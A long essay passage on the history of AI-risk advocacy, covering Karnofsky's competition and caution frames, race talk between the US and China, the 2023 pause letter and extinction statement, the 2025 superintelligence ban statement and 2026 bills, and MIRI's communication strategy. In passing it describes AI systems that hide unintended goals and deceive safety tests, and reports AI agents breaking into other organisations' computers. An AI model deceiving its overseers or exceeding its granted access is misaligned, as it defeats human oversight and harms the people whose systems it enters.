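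Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, to translate between languages. If nobody had founded OpenAI, some of its staff would presumably have worked on similar problems at Google or Facebook, so some of OpenAI's progress would have happened there instead. But OpenAI was quicker than Google to release a chatbot to the public, and its success in late 2022 pushed competitors to hurry.

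The warnings therefore seem to have affected who built advanced AI more than whether it was built. They may also have sped up its development, perhaps by a few years, though there is no way to test this. The case that they did is strongest for the period before about 2016, when general AI had so few backers that persuading one rich person could make a large difference. By 2020 the technology was attracting investors on its own.

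### Karnofsky's two frames

Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, returned to the subject in January 2023 with advice for people who wanted to talk about AI risk. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how a well-meant warning could lead a listener to join the race. The story goes as follows:

1. You want a friend to worry about AI. You need to convince them that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetime, and that building it hastily could be dangerous.
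2. Your friend will not care about the danger of something they consider unimportant, so you start with the power.
3. The power is easier to understand than the danger, so your friend accepts the first claim and not, or not yet, the second.
4. Your friend concludes that people or countries they like had better build powerful AI first, and goes off to help them.

Your friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the main concern is whether the right people build powerful AI first. You had hoped for the caution frame, in which the main concern is that a rush could ruin everyone, either because the AI develops dangerous goals of its own or because people use it to seize power permanently. People who think in terms of competition want to speed up the laboratories they trust and treat other countries as opponents, while those who think in terms of caution want to slow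 down and negotiate with those countries. Karnofsky saw merit in both frames but expected people to give competition too much weight.

Experience partly explains the difference in difficulty. Everyone knows of powerful technologies and of countries that gained by having them first. A machine that turns on its makers is familiar mainly from films, so the idea sounds childish until someone explains how developers train AI systems, why a system might learn goals nobody intended, and why it might hide them. Karnofsky was especially worried about national security officials, who he thought were used to asking whether a rival was ahead and less used to considering dangers that all countries share.

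Suppose 100 people hear a talk, 60 of them accept that AI will be very powerful, and 20 of those 60 also accept that it could turn on whoever builds it. The speaker has given 20 people a reason for caution and 40 a reason to race. Most of the 40 cannot build AI themselves, but if one of them is an investor or a defence minister, that person could matter more than all the others. If the speaker explained the danger well enough to convince 50 of the 60, only 10 people would leave with a reason to race.

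This is why Karnofsky thought two kinds of message were risky if people heard nothing else. One is that AI is hugely important and may arrive soon. The other is that AI is dangerous in some unspecified way, or only in ways that are easy to grasp. The second is risky because "dangerous" also suggests "powerful". Listeners who don't know what the danger is may also relax once somebody fixes a more obvious problem.

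He hoped that people would spread other messages instead:

- A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, would threaten all humans, including those who built it.
- AI systems might behave deceptively, so a system that passes its safety tests may still be unsafe.
- Companies should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it.
- Research on giving AI the intended goals is admirable work.
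- Companies and governments may need to act in unusual ways, for example by putting safety ahead of profit.
- The world is not ready.

He recommended talking repeatedly with people who already trust the speaker over trying to reach strangers with a viral post. He also said listeners should be able to defend their position in a detailed argument, which is a demanding standard.

Karnofsky had taken such precautions himself in 2021 with a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. He wrote about the danger of misaligned AI before he discussed how soon transformative AI might arrive. He chose a title about a century because he thought such a long period would excite the people he wanted to reach more than the people who worried him. He also accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, reasoning that hosts who came to him would treat the subject more carefully.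 He did not claim to have struck the right balance.

Readers can't check how often the story in the essay comes true, because Karnofsky wrote that he had seen it happen several times but should not give examples. Open Philanthropy, which he had helped to lead, had given OpenAI $30 million, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. These connections may have given him a good view of how founders react to warnings, but they also gave him a reason to favor an account that blames listeners' misunderstandings.

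The founding of OpenAI suggests that the problem is harder than Karnofsky's story implies. Altman and Musk had absorbed more than the first claim. They also believed that AI could destroy humanity, and this made them more eager to build it, because they thought someone less careful would otherwise build it first. In the invented example, some of the 20 who understood the danger might race too. To prevent this, a speaker would have to convince them that restraint is possible and that their good intentions are not much protection. Karnofsky's list touches on good intentions but includes little about whether restraint is possible.

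One reader of the essay thought that explaining a particular way AI could go wrong might lead listeners to believe that the whole problem would be solved once engineers had fixed it. Another pointed out that simplifying can help, since an audience may lack a short, accurate explanation. A third, Peter Slattery, had been posting about AI risk on LinkedIn. He no longer thought it likely that his warnings would be the first to alert somebody to AI's potential, because everyone there was already seeing posts about ChatGPT.

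### The language of a race

Karnofsky was describing what happens in one listener's mind. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had already considered what happens when companies and governments talk to one another this way. They distinguished the language of a race from an actual race. They acknowledged that the language reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small number of researchers and China announced that it intended to lead the world in AI. But they warned that the language itself could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They asked researchers to help find ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

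Two rivals can end up in a race that neither wanted. If one believes the other is racing, it will hurry, and the other will take its haste as proof of a race. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that "beliefs matter" and asked what could replace the arms-race framing. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the American defence think tank CNAS, argued that a country had less to fear from falling behind than from a contest in which everyone rushed unsafe systems into use. It opened with the Russian president Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Putin had said this to schoolchildren to encourage them to study science, so even a remark like this can be taken as evidence of a race.

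American talk of an AI race with China took off in 2017, after the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the idea. Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

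People who worried about existential risk also contributed to the American government's decision in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had once studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute, among the officials who did the preparatory work, and reports that Open Philanthropy had funded a think tank where several of them had worked. Over the following years, many of the officials in charge came to believe that AGI was close and that whichever country built it first would dominate the rest. This looks like Karnofsky's fourth step taken by a government, although restricting chips can also be a cautious policy because it slows at least one competitor. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, so on this point it was reporting against its funder's interest.

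China may not have been running the race that these officials feared. Transformer points out that the country's most detailed AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading existing applications through industry. Several heads of Chinese AI companies want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind the article, calls the idea of a race to decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

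Critics of the companies conclude that people should stop talking about all-powerful AI. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in the journal *Nature*, argues that such talk fuels competition between nations, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The American vice-president, JD Vance, showed this competitive thinking when he responded to the idea of a pause for safety by worrying that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, as quoted by Lawfare.

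But companies will keep talking about AI even if the people who favour caution stop. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that the "beat China" message was coming largely from inside the industry, which had direct access to the White House. In 2018, the facial-recognition business was reason enough for Zuckerberg to invoke China, without any warning about superintelligence. In the invented example, suppose the 60 listeners had already learned from advertisements and chatbots that AI would be powerful. A speaker who then convinces 20 of them of the danger creates no new racers and reduces the existing 60 to 40. Karnofsky similarly argued that if nobody had raised the alarm, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been using that time to prepare. On balance, he thought that would be worse.

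The strength of this reply depends on when the speaker makes the case. In 2010 few investors had heard a serious case for general AI, so a speaker at a Singularity Summit might well have been the first to present one to them. After ChatGPT the reply is much stronger, because people could no longer keep the idea of powerful AI from anyone who might want to build it by staying silent.

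## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute kept journalists out of its conference and published a mild letter about research priorities. In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute published a letter that called on companies to stop training more powerful AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed in May with a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence.

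| Text | Message | Demand | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies are racing to build AI that nobody can understand or reliably control | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Invited people first, then anyone |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI might cause human extinction | None, beyond making the risk a global priority | Experts and public figures whose identity the organisers had confirmed |
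| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A growing number of people oppose a rush to superintelligence | Prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Invited people first, then anyone |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) warned that machines might flood the media with propaganda, take everyone's jobs or eventually replace people. The letter asked companies to pause together, in a way that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. During the pause, researchers would agree on safety rules for independent experts to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and tracking of large computing centres. OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review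 before training new systems, and the letter argued that this point had come.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories first heard of the letter when they were asked to sign it. The letter leaked on social media before its launch, and pranksters added false names that the institute had to remove. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. The total was over 30,000 by September and 31,810 by August 2026, so almost everyone who signed did so in the first six months.

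A letter with so many proposals gives people many reasons not to sign. A researcher might fear superintelligence but see no use in a six-month delay. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote in *TIME* that governments should halt such work indefinitely. The central demand was also vague, since nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring power by the computation used in training. It also conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, so the pause could at best have allowed time to start them.

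### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not explain how AI might cause extinction or how to prevent it.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained this choice to the *New York Times* as a way to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular risks and remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). A menu of 30 policies, he said, "dilutes the message". People could sign whether they feared that AI would develop dangerous goals of its own or that terrorists would use it to design a disease, and whether they wanted a worldwide halt or only money for safety research.

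The centre also wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people know something and know that others know it too. Ten researchers in a laboratory might each worry about extinction but stay silent because they assume the other nine would laugh, and the silence seems to confirm the assumption. If all ten find their names on the same public list, they can start to talk. Hendrycks believed many people in AI were in this position, and called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

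He first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the major companies, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed the institute. More than 350 people had signed by the launch on 30 May, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders.

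The statement gained signatures by leaving out specifics. Altman could sign it and keep building more powerful models without contradicting it. It gave officials who took it seriously no guidance on whether to fund research, license companies or close them. Karnofsky had warned four months earlier that people who hear that AI is dangerous, but not how, may mainly conclude that it is powerful. On its own, the one-sentence statement is this kind of message, though many of its signatories explained the danger elsewhere.

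People also exaggerated the statement, even though it was brief. It compares priorities, but the headline of the centre's own press release put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War". A person can want the world to work on both problems without thinking them equally likely or equally bad. The press preferred the stronger version, and ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* described the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison".

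### Protests and campaigns

Both texts of 2023 depended on well-known signatories. That spring, some people who feared extinction from AI argued that advocates had never seriously tried to win over the general public. They thought years of arguing with technology enthusiasts online had made advocates too pessimistic about persuading everyone else. Their own friends outside the industry agreed almost at once when they raised the subject. These friends had long known the idea from films, and ChatGPT made it seem real.

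They also answered people who wanted to wait. A campaign takes months to prepare, they argued, so advocates should start even if the best time to launch it was still to come. Offending the companies would do little harm, since the companies had done little for safety out of goodwill. Governments might join the race, but they would notice the power of AI anyway, and it was better that they hear about the danger at the same time. A public movement also seemed likely to form with or without the people who had studied the problem longest. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about the Singularity in 2000.

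The evidence for this was thin, because friends are an easy audience and agreeing over dinner commits them to nothing. But the complaint that nobody had made a proper attempt was fair, because the Singularity Institute had given up on pamphlets after trying one. One reader added that a movement has to give frightened people something concrete to do, or their fear is wasted and may harm them.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in spring 2023, and its members held their first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels that May. In November they demonstrated at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding an international summit on AI safety. These protests were small, and far more people signed the petitions than took part.

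In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five American states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. In March the institute helped unions, churches and political groups agree on 34 principles for AI, including criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

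### The call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is brief, like the extinction statement, but it also makes a demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A short preamble defines superintelligence and lists possible harms from unemployment to extinction, so signatories need not believe in any particular one.

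The organisers looked for political variety. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. Around the end of October, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000.

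The current number of signatures is unclear. The statement's website showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but another of the institute's pages showed 134,015 in August. Either the number nearly doubled in a month or the two pages count differently.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2025 statement, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, had not. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman had all signed the extinction statement, and Musk had signed the pause letter. The 2025 statement had broader support in politics and religion than the extinction statement, but less among AI industry leaders.

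The demand probably explains why the executives did not sign. But their companies also had more money at stake by 2025, which complicates the comparison with 2023. The two texts of 2023 make a better test because they appeared about two months apart. As Roose reported, few people at the leading companies signed the pause letter, yet three chief executives signed the statement, which made no demands of them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of all the major American developers in 2025 but did not expect them to sign, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

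Some of the remaining breadth came from ambiguity. Russell signed a call for a "prohibition" and then wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. Both objected to the companies' plans, but they might want quite different laws.

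The institute published a poll to show that the public agreed. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's account of the launch, reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not show that, because the other 95% presumably includes people with no opinion.

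### The argument over vagueness

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and argued that it was pleasant to sign only because it left out how to enforce a ban. In his view, a real ban would need a global body with the power to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that much power would be dangerous too. He also did not see how existing research could continue if developers first had to prove that its eventual product was safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed the statement, summarised the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

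The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out a plan. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is much easier to enforce. He is right about enforcement, and the comparison supports only the claim that a movement can begin without a finished law, not that a workable law exists.

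Mowshowitz also argued, against Ball, that if nobody may object to superintelligence until they have a complete plan for stopping it, companies will build it by default as soon as they can. Ball preferred smaller, practical measures, which Mowshowitz welcomed but expected to be insufficient.

### Hype, present harms and the missing pause

On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. An executive who says AI could end humanity also implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. The suspicion was reasonable, because AI companies exaggerate. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI researcher claimed that ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems when it had only found existing solutions online.

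Marketing does not explain why so many professors with nothing to sell signed, or why Hinton gave up a job at Google. Nor does it explain why the executives signed only one of the three texts, since the other two made AI sound just as powerful and would have been equally good advertising. Their choice fits a narrower suspicion, that they were glad to acknowledge the danger as long as nobody asked them to stop. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype by saying that AI systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, and that although it might be wrong about how soon general AI would arrive, the consequences would be profound if it was right.

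Other technologists answered the warnings with a letter rejecting the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity. By July 2023, more than 1,370 people had signed it, including company founders and academics (Taylor, 2023). That was nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its launch. The number of signatures on either document proves little about whether AI is safe. The names are better evidence of what informed people believe, especially when signing goes against their interests.

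People who study the harms AI already causes also criticized the pause letter. The letter's first citation was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. Within days, the paper's listed authors responded that the letter fed hype about imaginary powerful minds and drew attention away from companies that were exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. The institute replied that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and action against misleading claims about AI. The Center for AI Safety likewise called it crucial to address harms people were already suffering.

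These replies show that the organisers cared about present harms, but their warnings may still have drawn attention away from those harms. Reporters and politicians have limited time, and a headline about extinction could displace a story about biased software. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether such warnings distract readers. The pause letter is a doubtful example of a distracting warning, since it also included concerns about propaganda and job losses.

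The simplest criticism is that no pause followed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) said Silicon Valley had not heeded the letter. Musk was quietly founding his own AI company around the time he signed. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". That defends his judgement but makes the letter look somewhat worse, because it called for an immediate pause without mentioning that its organiser did not expect the companies to agree. By 2025 Tegmark hoped instead to make the race so disreputable that the American government would step in.

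Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did harm. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad it existed, which he later called a mistake. In his view, it weakened the better statement that followed, and for years opponents used it as a "club" against anyone who worried about advanced AI, claiming that all such people wanted an immediate pause. Nobody has measured this effect, but he was a sympathetic observer with no obvious reason to invent it.

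### Attention and law

Newspapers around the world reported all three letters, and people could sign the extinction statement in 2023 without seeming eccentric, which would have been hard in 2010. The letters' effect on policy is much harder to establish than the attention they got.

In the week of the pause letter, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. An advocacy group filed a complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, to stop new releases of GPT. The institute said that UNESCO had used the pause letter to press for faster progress, which is plausible, but the framework dated from 2021, and the advocacy group's complaint was only a request.

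Governments' interest in AI had grown before the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. Earlier that month, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden, and Altman had asked senators to regulate the industry. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI but did not restrict anyone. The extinction statement may have made it easier for officials to mention catastrophic harm, but ChatGPT alone would have given governments a reason to meet.

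Bills to ban superintelligence followed in September 2026, eleven months after the institute's statement. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the British Parliament. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support, since bills of this type rarely become law.

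The British campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, cited the 2025 statement as a sign of growing political momentum. But he also credited the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned that AI could kill everyone, and wrote that the 70 lawmakers spoke up three days later. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* points out that the bill followed incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also connects the British and American bills with fears of systems escaping human control. The statement may have gathered allies who were ready when these events happened, but it probably did not produce the bills by itself.

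In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills on 23 and 24 September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported in November that both were still in committee. Casar's bill would pause the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations until a new government department had staff and safety rules. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly twice that much computation to train GPT-4, so the bill's threshold is close to the pause letter's. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

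These bills had to define superintelligence, which the 2025 statement had done only in a brief preamble, and their definitions differ. The American bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The British bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the American bill would ban. This is close to what Ball had feared. Someone who signed the statement to stop a future superintelligence could consistently oppose both bills.

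By December 2026 the British government had moved partway toward what the lawmakers wanted. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. It also said he would put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The lawmakers had asked him to use that position to seek an international agreement. He proposed shared standards and independent checks on developers, but not a ban.

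## MIRI's campaign since 2024 to state the danger in full

MIRI now asks for more than any of the open letters did. It wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems everywhere, and it says publicly that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. This is a large change for MIRI, which gave up on reaching ordinary readers after one pamphlet and then spent years on mathematics.

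### From research to persuasion

MIRI's staff began appealing to the public after they lost confidence in their research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the programme MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed". His colleagues spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out "through hard work alone".

On 29 March 2023, days after the pause letter, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large new AI systems, under an international agreement that governments would enforce by bombing data centres that violated it, if necessary. The article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The traffic doesn't show that readers agreed, but non-specialists received the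 article better than MIRI's staff had expected.

MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update why it would now put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would learn to make superintelligence safe in time, and slightly more hopeful that governments might stop its development. They had been struck by a Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests for their probability of doom. They thought the new strategy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan they knew of.

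Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers would achieve more than public appeals built on philosophy. She did not expect much success with regulation in the next one to three years. No government had halted frontier development by late 2026, which fits her doubts.

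Another critic replied that great scientific advances often look impossible until somebody makes them. The critic counted only 10 to 20 people who had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and said their failure therefore proved little. Others worried that if the next few years brought progress on safety, or something the public could not distinguish from it, people might stop believing MIRI's other warnings too. A MIRI staff member accepted this, saying that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong.

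### The communications strategy

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the new approach on 29 May 2024 in the organization's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024). Legislators form coalitions by compromising, and she expected compromise to weaken a law to prevent extinction until it was useless. She thought legislators would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that the technology would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI therefore wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it.

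As an interim measure, MIRI asks governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls over computing power that would let them halt dangerous projects if they decided to. An official can support this without yet believing that a halt is necessary. MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually, once they know how to do it safely.

MIRI's strategy has three audiences. The first is policymakers and their staff, because they can make the rules. Many of them cannot check technical claims, so the second audience is the people they consult, especially national security advisers who are used to thinking about risk. MIRI does not expect to convince most recognised AI experts. The third audience is the general public, because elected politicians have reason to heed its demands. Duleba also wanted to keep arguing with technical specialists, since nobody else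 could hold MIRI to a high standard.

Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and avoid seeming weird. She gave three reasons for refusing. The first was that many organisations already took the diplomatic approach, which left a gap for someone candid, and she said many of their employees privately agreed with MIRI. The second was that audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. The most important was that MIRI was asking for drastic measures, and a mild description of the danger would not persuade anyone to take them.

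Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that respond to the news. Using both gives MIRI several chances to convince the same person, who might hear a MIRI researcher on a talk show, read a MIRI book, and then subscribe to a newsletter as a regular reminder of the subject. MIRI decided to start with rock content because its benefits would last longest.

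The strategy also lists what the communications team would leave to others. It would not organise protests, though some staff attended them as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because Duleba thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time was already scarce and MIRI wanted a second spokesperson.

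### The first year

Mitchell Howe, one of the new writers, had taught high school English for nineteen years. Howe (2024), *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, describes the rules he worked under. Writers may not use arguments they know to be weak, soften their wording to seem respectable, or make remarks that might make the subject partisan. They also may not ask for more than they want as a bargaining tactic, as a union might demand a 10% pay rise to get 5%. When MIRI asks for a halt that might last decades, it means that anything less would be inadequate.

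Howe thought readers might discount an honest statement as a sales pitch because they are used to people who exaggerate. The more engaging he made his writing, the more he worried that they would look for a hidden motive.

Some of his readers questioned whether MIRI's certainty was honest. One argued that experts' estimates of the danger range from about 1% to 99%, and that it would be fairer and more persuasive to say that nobody knows, since a 50% chance of everyone dying ought to alarm people enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI had never claimed to represent a scientific consensus and that other organisations could do so. That is a fair defence of MIRI's honesty, but it does not answer the point about persuasion. A legislator who hears MIRI say that everyone will die, and then finds a qualified expert who disagrees, may dismiss the whole subject.

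MIRI's own assessment of 2024 was mixed. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reports that the team began the year with two people and hired three more. Its new website missed its launch date, and some of the staff were disappointed by how little they had published. Demand for interviews had fallen somewhat since 2023. The biggest obstacle was the writing, because senior staff and new writers each doubted that the other group's approach would work. The senior staff knew the many ways in which clever technical readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers were used to explaining hard ideas to ordinary people.

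Duleba concluded that this disagreement was delaying publication, and that the team would have to settle some of it by experiment. The staff began to test messages and interview people about their reactions, so MIRI started collecting systematic evidence about its tone only after choosing it. For 2025 the team planned to publish faster and accept some awkwardness.

### Soares's case for courage

Soares made the fullest argument for blunt speech in mid-2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He was addressing people who already feared superintelligence, particularly those working on policy. His argument runs as follows:

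1. Many of these people talk to officials about a milder danger than the one that worries them, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because they expect it to sound more reasonable.
2. Listeners take their cue from the speaker. If you seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they will treat the belief as shameful. If you treat it as a serious threat, they are more likely to do so too.
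3. A nervous, apologetic mention of extinction is therefore a poor test of whether people are willing to hear about it.
4. Hedged concern sounds suspicious, because the speaker's arguments and remedies don't fit the danger that the speaker has in mind.
5. Advocates should therefore name the danger they actually fear.

Soares used "courage" to mean stating the danger plainly, not speaking aggressively. Advocates can tell senators that they don't have to agree, offer to explain the reasons, and work with them on other matters in the meantime. He also thought advocates underestimated their support, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had acknowledged the risk.

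Soares described a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest suggestion from any of them was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might begin to wipe humanity out in as little as three years. Soares could not share the details of most such meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials voice greater worries than the people trying to persuade them.

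Soares's main example of suspicious hedging was SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As Soares summarised it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters, some of them his friends, to write openly about extinction and propose stronger rules. One drafter thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares thought the mild bill had failed to get the message across. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance spoke about AI rules as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and he asked why anyone who expected to die would request annual paperwork. He conceded that the veto fitted both explanations.

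Soares thought he had better evidence in the early reactions to his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction did not reply, most people working in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The responses from the seven professionals are the most useful part of this evidence because Soares reported how many declined. But he and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask, and endorsing a book takes much less commitment than voting for a law.

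### Objections to the argument

The replies to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong were mostly friendly, but they exposed several weaknesses. One is that a dramatic claim about extinction can trigger the defences people have against wild arguments. Philosophers give the example of an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomically large reward for handing over a wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying. Conspiracy theorists and sellers of miracle cures make similar appeals every day, and most people have learned to ignore them without working out the odds.

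Soares replied that people have the reflex when they are told to worry about a very unlikely event because it would be so terrible. He wanted advocates who believe the danger is large to say so. This is a good answer for people who will listen to the reasons. It helps less with those who hear only the conclusion, since a stranger who says you will probably die sounds at least as much like a crank as one who mentions a small risk.

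Another critic agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed but thought it a mistake to treat a contested belief as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or realises how many people disagree, and may feel unable to ask why the speaker believes it. The critic recommended signalling which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI matters a great deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take everything people own. Soares answered that he did not want anyone to feign certainty, but to begin with what they were sure of. For many, this was that companies were recklessly trying to build something they did not understand.

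The advice is also harder to follow for people less pessimistic than Soares. One contributor put the danger at around 25% and thought some ways of stopping AI would make matters worse. This person compared the call to stop with the Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's rule, made without control over what replaced it. For someone with these views, a plain "stop" would be less honest than a longer answer.

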